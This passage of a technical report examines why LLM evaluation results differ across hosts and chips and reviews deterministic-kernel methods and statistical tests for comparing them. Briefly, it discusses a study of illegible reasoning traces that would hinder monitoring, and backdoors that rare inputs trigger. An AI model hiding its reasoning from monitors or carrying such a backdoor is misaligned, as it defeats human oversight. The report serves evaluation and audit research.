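| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

Azure's result was caused by Microsoft's use of an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Artificial Analysis had asked for "high" effort, but every request ran at "medium". After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure matched the leading hosts. CompactifAI specialises in heavily compressed models, which probably explains its low score.

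Cerebras and Groq design their own chips, yet by 20 August they had the same median score as hosts that use ordinary GPUs, 93.3% (28 of 30 problems). This suggests that very different hardware can give the same benchmark result when the software is right. But the test is not sensitive, because a model with a score this high has few borderline problems left and a median over 32 runs hides small differences.

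Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a broader test of five open-weight models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The research group averaged four runs per host and found that scores differed between hosts for every model. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models.

The causes it identified were mostly mundane. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Several cut the model off before it finished reasoning because they limited answers to a shorter length than advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting when requests came through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each one to one of many hosts. As a result, gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels of effort. A similar problem may explain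 Amazon's low score in the Artificial Analysis test.

Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after several attempts, so some of the gaps reflect how reliable a host was rather than how well the model answered. Epoch AI does not normally count failed requests this way for the scores on its own website. It also notes that changing how a model is split across GPUs has a small but measurable effect. It did not compare the hosts' chips separately, so the test can't show how much the chips contributed to the gaps.

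The developer's own service is a natural reference point, but Epoch AI points out that it often has weaker data protection than other hosts. Evaluators may therefore avoid it when they want to keep their questions secret, as they might with sensitive questions that test for dangerous capabilities.

Choosing a single host does not guarantee consistent answers either. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used eight models to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence through the routing service OpenRouter 100 times. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts rather than between them. Changing batch sizes could cause this, and so could a host running several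 chips or software versions under one name. When the researchers ran the same task on their own hardware at temperature 0, the results were perfectly reproducible.

Differences between hosts have also undermined a safety finding. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reported that DeepSeek's R1 often filled its reasoning with nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a clear final answer. If the model does reason this way, its reasoning will be harder to monitor for signs of bad behaviour.

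*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the R1 experiment with the original code and a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No answer in the rerun scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. Both hosts apparently used 8-bit floating-point weights, so the number format alone doesn't explain the gap. The original paper's author accepted that a faulty setup at the first host had probably contaminated the results, and that the paper no longer had good evidence for some of its claims.

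### What researchers disclose

Readers can spot such problems only if they know how the researchers ran the model. Pape and colleagues surveyed 9,018 papers in which researchers had run open models themselves, and found that 6,098 linked to a GitHub repository. Of those repositories, 3,860 (63%) contained an environment specification, a file that lists the software the code needs. Another 1,778 had code but no such file, and the other 460 were empty, had been deleted or contained only documentation.

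About 43% of all the papers had a specification that the survey could confirm. These specifications may not give exact version numbers, and they usually cover the software but not the chip. The survey looked for the inference engine and the software environment, so it doesn't show how many papers named their hardware.

Pape and colleagues recommend that people who run models themselves report the hardware, the engine and its version, the number format and any optimisation settings. Users of a commercial service usually can't find out most of this. They can report the provider, the exact model name, the date and any "system fingerprint", a code that some providers return to identify the configuration that produced an answer. Researchers should also record which host handled each request sent through a service such as OpenRouter.

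### What official guidance asks for

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models could begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

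That chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that their results also hold in real use. This should matter to a developer that tests on one chip and serves customers on another, because the developer needs some reason to expect the same results on both.

The code also requires testers to try to bring out a model's full abilities in a way that matches how people are expected to use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples of what developers might adjust, including computing time, rate limits, tools and prompts, but the chip is not among them.

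In the United States, guidance on evaluations is voluntary and still in draft. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide is meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on that draft in July 2026 with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document advises evaluators to record the provider and any known details of how it serves the model. Its examples are the length of text the model accepts and the compression of its weights, not the chip. It also warns that batching can change answers at temperature 0, and that bugs in an inference engine can degrade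 a model in ways that are hard to see in an overall score.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking for a degraded model by trying a small exploratory set of questions, and suggests using two to five, to see whether the results roughly match published scores. That few questions can reveal only severe faults. A model whose accuracy fell from 93% to 80%, as on Azure, would still answer all five questions correctly about a third of the time.

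The guidance mainly covers capability tests that a computer can grade. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and tests of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals. It therefore leaves out many of the evaluations that matter most for safety.

NIST is also drafting a standard for the documents that developers publish about their models. The July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has an optional field for the stability and reproducibility of evaluation results, but no field for the chip or the inference engine. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, and leaves documentation of complete AI systems to future work. A developer could follow the template without naming the version of vLLM it used, even though an outdated version was enough to lower Azure's score by 13 points.

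## Can evaluations be made to match, and at what cost?

Evaluators can get the same answers every time on one kind of GPU, and they can make differences in answers between NVIDIA GPUs very rare. Nobody appears to have published a language-model evaluation that matched bit for bit on accelerators from different makers. Evaluators can instead accept that some answers will change and test whether the overall result stays the same.

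### Fixing the software

The easiest step is to use the same engine, library versions, attention routine, number format, prompt template and sampling settings on both machines. This removes the causes of many of the largest gaps between systems, such as Ollama's repetition penalty and Azure's outdated copy of vLLM, although it doesn't make the arithmetic match. Chips from different makers need different libraries, so evaluators comparing them can only record which libraries they used. If the evaluation does heavy numerical work on a CPU, they can also pin the code path in MKL or OpenBLAS.

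Even with identical software, cuBLAS can choose different kernels on different GPUs, and a request's result can still depend on the batch size.

### Repeatable answers on one kind of GPU

Batch-invariant kernels solve the batch-size problem. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use the same kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention kernels usually vary how many pieces they cut a long text into, so Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces. A text of 1,000 stored tokens, for example, always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

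In one speed test, a single GPU answered 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of another engine, SGLang, processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode when all requests were available from the start. When 12 new requests arrived every second, deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds.

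Estimates of the slowdown for matrix multiplication alone vary widely. Thinking Machines found that its kernels, which it had not fully optimised, were about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on an H100, with matrix sizes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found a peak speed 63% lower than cuBLAS's.

These kernels also slow down requests that don't need them. In one test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang switched the whole batch to the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

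Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 to avoid this. It generates text quickly and then checks it:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes those tokens together in a pass whose input always has the same shape. Most GPU kernels add in the same order whenever the shape is the same, so this pass is repeatable.
3. If the tokens agree, the server releases them. Otherwise it keeps those before the first disagreement, takes the recomputed token at that point and continues from there.
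4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, so that small differences can't affect later tokens.

The check takes little time because a model can process many known tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. In the 11-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. It regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

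Gond and colleagues tested LLM-42 with one 8-billion-parameter model on H100s. LLM-42's check relies on the GPU's own kernels, so a different GPU may give a different, though repeatable, answer. Batch-invariant kernels have the same limitation unless they also keep the arithmetic the same across GPUs.

### LayerCast

Computing in FP32 makes differences between GPUs much rarer, but Yuan and colleagues say it takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, used 34% less memory than full FP32. It stores the weights of the model's linear layers (the layers that multiply by a matrix of weights) in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. The conversion is exact because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number.

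They tested it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two or four A100s at three batch sizes. On AIME'24, the model scored 43.3% in all six setups, the same as in full FP32. On MATH500, it scored 86.6% or 86.8%, compared with 85.4% to 88.6% in BF16.

The benefit was smaller on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The standard deviation of the score across setups was 0.44 points with LayerCast and 0.66 points in BF16. Full FP32 did no better than LayerCast there. In a wider test with two types of GPU, another reasoning model still wrote different texts for 30% of these problems in FP32. Even rare token changes have many chances to occur in a long answer.

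LayerCast is the FP32 method that Cooper and colleagues ran on the A100, L40S and H100, where almost every text matched. They explain that it is slow because a GPU generating text spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and LayerCast's multiplications read the temporary FP32 copy, which is twice as large as the stored weights.

### ReproFuse

ReproFuse, the fixed-order method from Cooper and colleagues, makes the linear layers match exactly. It reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the multiplication kernel, which halves the amount of weight data the multiplication has to read. Its kernels follow four rules:

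1. **Standard arithmetic only.** Every dot product uses FP32 fused multiply-adds on the GPU's ordinary units. IEEE 754 specifies their results to the last bit, unlike those of the tensor cores.
2. **No autotuning.** The matrix sizes alone determine the kernel's configuration. One configuration handles batches of up to 64 rows and another handles larger ones.
3. **Fixed splitting.** The length of a dot product determines how many segments the kernel cuts it into, whatever the number of SMs on the GPU. A second kernel adds the subtotals in a fixed order.
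4. **Batch invariance.** For batches of 1 to 64 requests, the same request always goes through the same operations.

With these rules, neither the GPU model nor the server's load can change the order of addition, so any GPU that follows IEEE 754 should return the same bits. The linear layers matched in every test on the A100, L40S and H100.

Most of the rules add little computing time. For the matrix sizes the models used, the fixed configurations were typically 1.4% slower than the best one available, and 21.9% slower in the worst case. Retuning for each batch size would have saved 5 to 25% of the multiplication time on the A100 and H100 for batches of up to 16 requests, and 2 to 9% for batches of 32. Just above 64 rows, however, a tuned kernel was about three times as fast as the fixed one.

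Giving up the tensor cores slows multiplications far more, with typical ones taking 2.4 to 5.6 times as long as with TF32. Tensor cores are normally at least as fast in BF16 as in TF32, so ReproFuse probably slows multiplications by at least that much compared with ordinary BF16 inference. Cooper and colleagues chart the running times of whole evaluations in BF16 but don't state an overall slowdown.

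ReproFuse completed evaluations 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. The L40S benefits most because it has fast FP32 units but relatively slow memory. The H100 also loses its main advantage when tensor cores aren't used, and the L40S was faster than the H100 on four of the five layer multiplications timed in a small Llama model. An evaluator who wants exact results may therefore gain little from a more powerful GPU.

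The rules don't cover attention, normalisation or the choice of token, so the logits can still differ. The decision margin was identical to the last bit at 98.4% of steps between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% in comparisons with the H100. The remaining shifts were so small, with a median of about 0.000008 nats, that only one answer's text still changed. Exact agreement would require at least a fixed-order attention kernel. The tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a single GPU, so they don't show whether results match when a larger model is split across several.

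### Replaying GPU arithmetic on a CPU

An auditor may want to check a result from someone else's GPU without asking the owner to use slower kernels. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that imitates NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU.

They first had to work out how the tensor cores add, since NVIDIA doesn't document it. In one test, they made a chosen group of products very large, with positive and negative values that cancelled, and made the rest tiny. If the hardware adds the large products separately, they sum to zero and the tiny products stay in the total. If it adds some of the tiny products in the same step, it aligns them with the large ones and cuts off their digits.

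The researchers tried every possible group among sixteen products and found that the A100's generation adds them in two blocks of eight, while the H100's generation adds all sixteen in one step. The H100's generation also keeps 25 bits during the addition instead of 24.

The CPU version produced the same bits as the GPUs for 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The tests covered the GPU generations of the A100, L40S and H100 and included the number formats FP16, BF16 and FP8. Badash and colleagues consider the CPU's slow speed acceptable because an auditor needs to repeat a calculation only once.

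They leave attention, complete models and other makers' chips to future work. To replay a real model, an auditor would also need to know how the original kernels divided each long sum, and NVIDIA doesn't publish the rules cuBLAS uses for that.

### Matching across makers

OPEN-1B, a project to make a model's training checkable, goes furthest. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model with RepOps, a library they designed to return the same bits on x86 and ARM processors and on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs.

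RepOps also fixes the order of addition, but it has to deal with more differences between chips than ReproFuse does:

- RepOps never fuses a multiplication with an addition, which leaves the compiler no choice to make.
- Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while the other chips keep them by default. RepOps makes every chip replace them.
- The same random seed gives different numbers on different platforms, so RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

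For results to match on numbers near zero, every chip has to handle them the way the least capable chip does. MKL's `COMPATIBLE` setting similarly limits every processor to SSE2.

Making results match across chips slows training considerably. With 8-bit integer arithmetic, training was 5.2 times as slow as an ordinary PyTorch version on 48 H100s and 6.8 times as slow on eight. RepOps's BF16 kernels were 12.2 times as slow on eight. The researchers chose 8-bit arithmetic partly to limit the slowdown, and they trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B.

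Donaghy and colleagues released a tool that lets anyone repeat a training step on their own hardware and compare the result with the published one. An evaluation needs only part of the computation in a training step, so the same approach could in principle make evaluations match. But they built the tool to audit training, and it doesn't show that benchmark scores or refusals match across chip makers.

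| Method | What matches | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Repeated answers on one type of GPU | NVIDIA GPUs |
| LLM-42 | Repeated answers on one type of GPU | H100 |
| LayerCast | Nearly all texts on different GPUs | A100, L40S, H100 |
| ReproFuse | Linear layers, bit for bit | A100, L40S, H100 |
| Hawkeye | Matrix multiplications on a GPU and a CPU | Generations of the A100, L40S and H100 |
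| RepOps | Training steps, bit for bit | x86 and ARM processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs |

RepOps is the only method in the table whose developers say it works across accelerators from different makers, but it does not support AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Pazienza's AlphaFold 3 results on TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs nearly matched, but the predicted coordinates differed slightly.

### Comparing results item by item

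Evaluators who don't need bit-identical results can run the same items on both chips and count the labels that change. They should also look at the direction of the changes.

Suppose researchers give a model 10,000 different harmful requests on chip A and again on chip B, and 16 labels flip. That is a rate of 0.16%, the same as Kadadekar's estimate for changes in batch size. On chip A, the model complied with 20 of the requests. The table shows two ways the flips could divide:

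| Refused on A, complied on B | Complied on A, refused on B | Failures on A | Failures on B | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 20 | 32 | +0.12 points |

If the chip has no consistent effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 16 tosses split 14 to 2, or more unevenly, is

2 × (120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.4%.

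Here 120, 16 and 1 count the ways to get 14, 15 and 16 heads, and the factor of 2 includes the same results with tails. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. A 14–2 split is therefore good evidence that the model complies more often on chip B, while an 8–8 split gives no sign of a difference.

The totals alone would be much less convincing. If researchers had used different requests on each chip and found 20 and 32 failures, a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

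The calculation assumes the flips are independent. If most of the 14 came from rewordings of one request, the evidence would be much weaker. The researchers should also read all 16 pairs of replies, in case some flips are scoring errors. Even with an 8–8 split, one of the new failures could be far more dangerous than the others.

### Deciding how much difference is acceptable

To show that two chips agree, researchers need more than the absence of a significant difference, because a small test will miss most differences. They can use an equivalence test, in which they choose the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, before the runs. They conclude that the chips agree only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The confidence level is 90% because the procedure tests each direction separately, with a 5% error rate for each.

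With n items, b flips towards failure and c flips away from it, the interval is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The interval runs from −0.066 to +0.066 percentage points for the 8–8 split and from +0.054 to +0.186 points for the 14–2 split. With a margin of 0.1 points, the 8–8 result passes and the 14–2 result fails.

With a margin of 0.2 points, both would pass, even though the 14–2 difference is probably real. That margin would be too wide here because it would let the failure rate double from 0.2% to 0.4%, whereas a 0.2-point difference would hardly matter for a maths score of around 90%. Researchers should base the margin on the decision the evaluation informs and set it in advance so that they can't adjust it to fit the result.

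If two chips really have the same failure rate, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × f/m²,

where f is the share of labels that flip and m is the margin. With f = 0.16% and m = 0.1 points, the test needs about 13,700 requests. A capability benchmark where 10% of answers flip needs about 8,600 questions to show agreement within one point. With the 500 questions of MATH500, the smallest practical margin would be about 4 points.

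### Measuring ordinary variation

Researchers can separate the chip's effect from the effects of sampling and batch size by running the evaluation three times on each of two chips. They can then compare the three pairs of runs on chip A, the three on chip B and the nine pairs with one run from each chip.

If two runs on the same chip typically differ on 15 labels and two runs on different chips differ on 16, changing the chip adds very little variation. If the numbers are 3 and 16, changing the chip does affect individual answers, although the overall score may stay the same.

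Climate scientists have a similar problem when they move a model to a new computer, because a change in the last digit eventually produces different weather. Developers of the Community Earth System Model, a large American climate model, run it many times on a trusted machine with tiny changes to the starting temperatures. They check whether a few runs on the new machine fall within the normal spread of those results. Evaluators could measure an AI model's variation in a similar way and use it to judge whether a difference between chips is unusual.

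For evaluations that use sampling, Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs and reporting the average score, average answer length and error bars. They warn that small benchmarks need more runs when the model uses a 16-bit format. If resources allow only one run with greedy decoding, they recommend FP32.

### Which kind of match does an evaluation need?

Exact matching is most useful for audits. An auditor may want to check that a company ran the model it claims to have run, rather than a smaller, cheaper one. If the auditor can reproduce the calculation exactly, any difference means that the company did something else or described its setup incorrectly. Badash and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could hide a change within any small differences the auditor has to allow.

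Engineers also need exact replay for debugging. When a model fails once in 10,000 requests, they need to reproduce that failure and then change one part of the system at a time.

Most evaluations don't need bit-level reproducibility, although Gond and colleagues list evaluation runs and safety audits among the tasks that do. A model can refuse 99% of harmful requests on each of two chips, for example, even if the wording of its responses differs between them. An exact match also doesn't make a score more accurate. A benchmark with 30 problems is too small to measure a model's ability precisely on any hardware.

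Exact matching can also mean testing a different system from the one people use. A company that serves a model in BF16 on tensor cores but evaluates it with ReproFuse has not tested its production kernels. An evaluation with special kernels could have missed the Anthropic TPU bug that depended on the surrounding operations. A statistical comparison can run on the production servers without changing them. It is less suited to very rare failures, which take tens of thousands of requests to detect, and it can't rule out a backdoor that only a few unusual inputs trigger.

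Researchers can combine the two approaches by comparing the production systems statistically, then using batch-invariant kernels to rerun the requests whose answers flipped on each chip. If the answers still differ between the chips, changing batch sizes can't be the reason, and engineers can replay those requests to look for the operation where the results first diverge.
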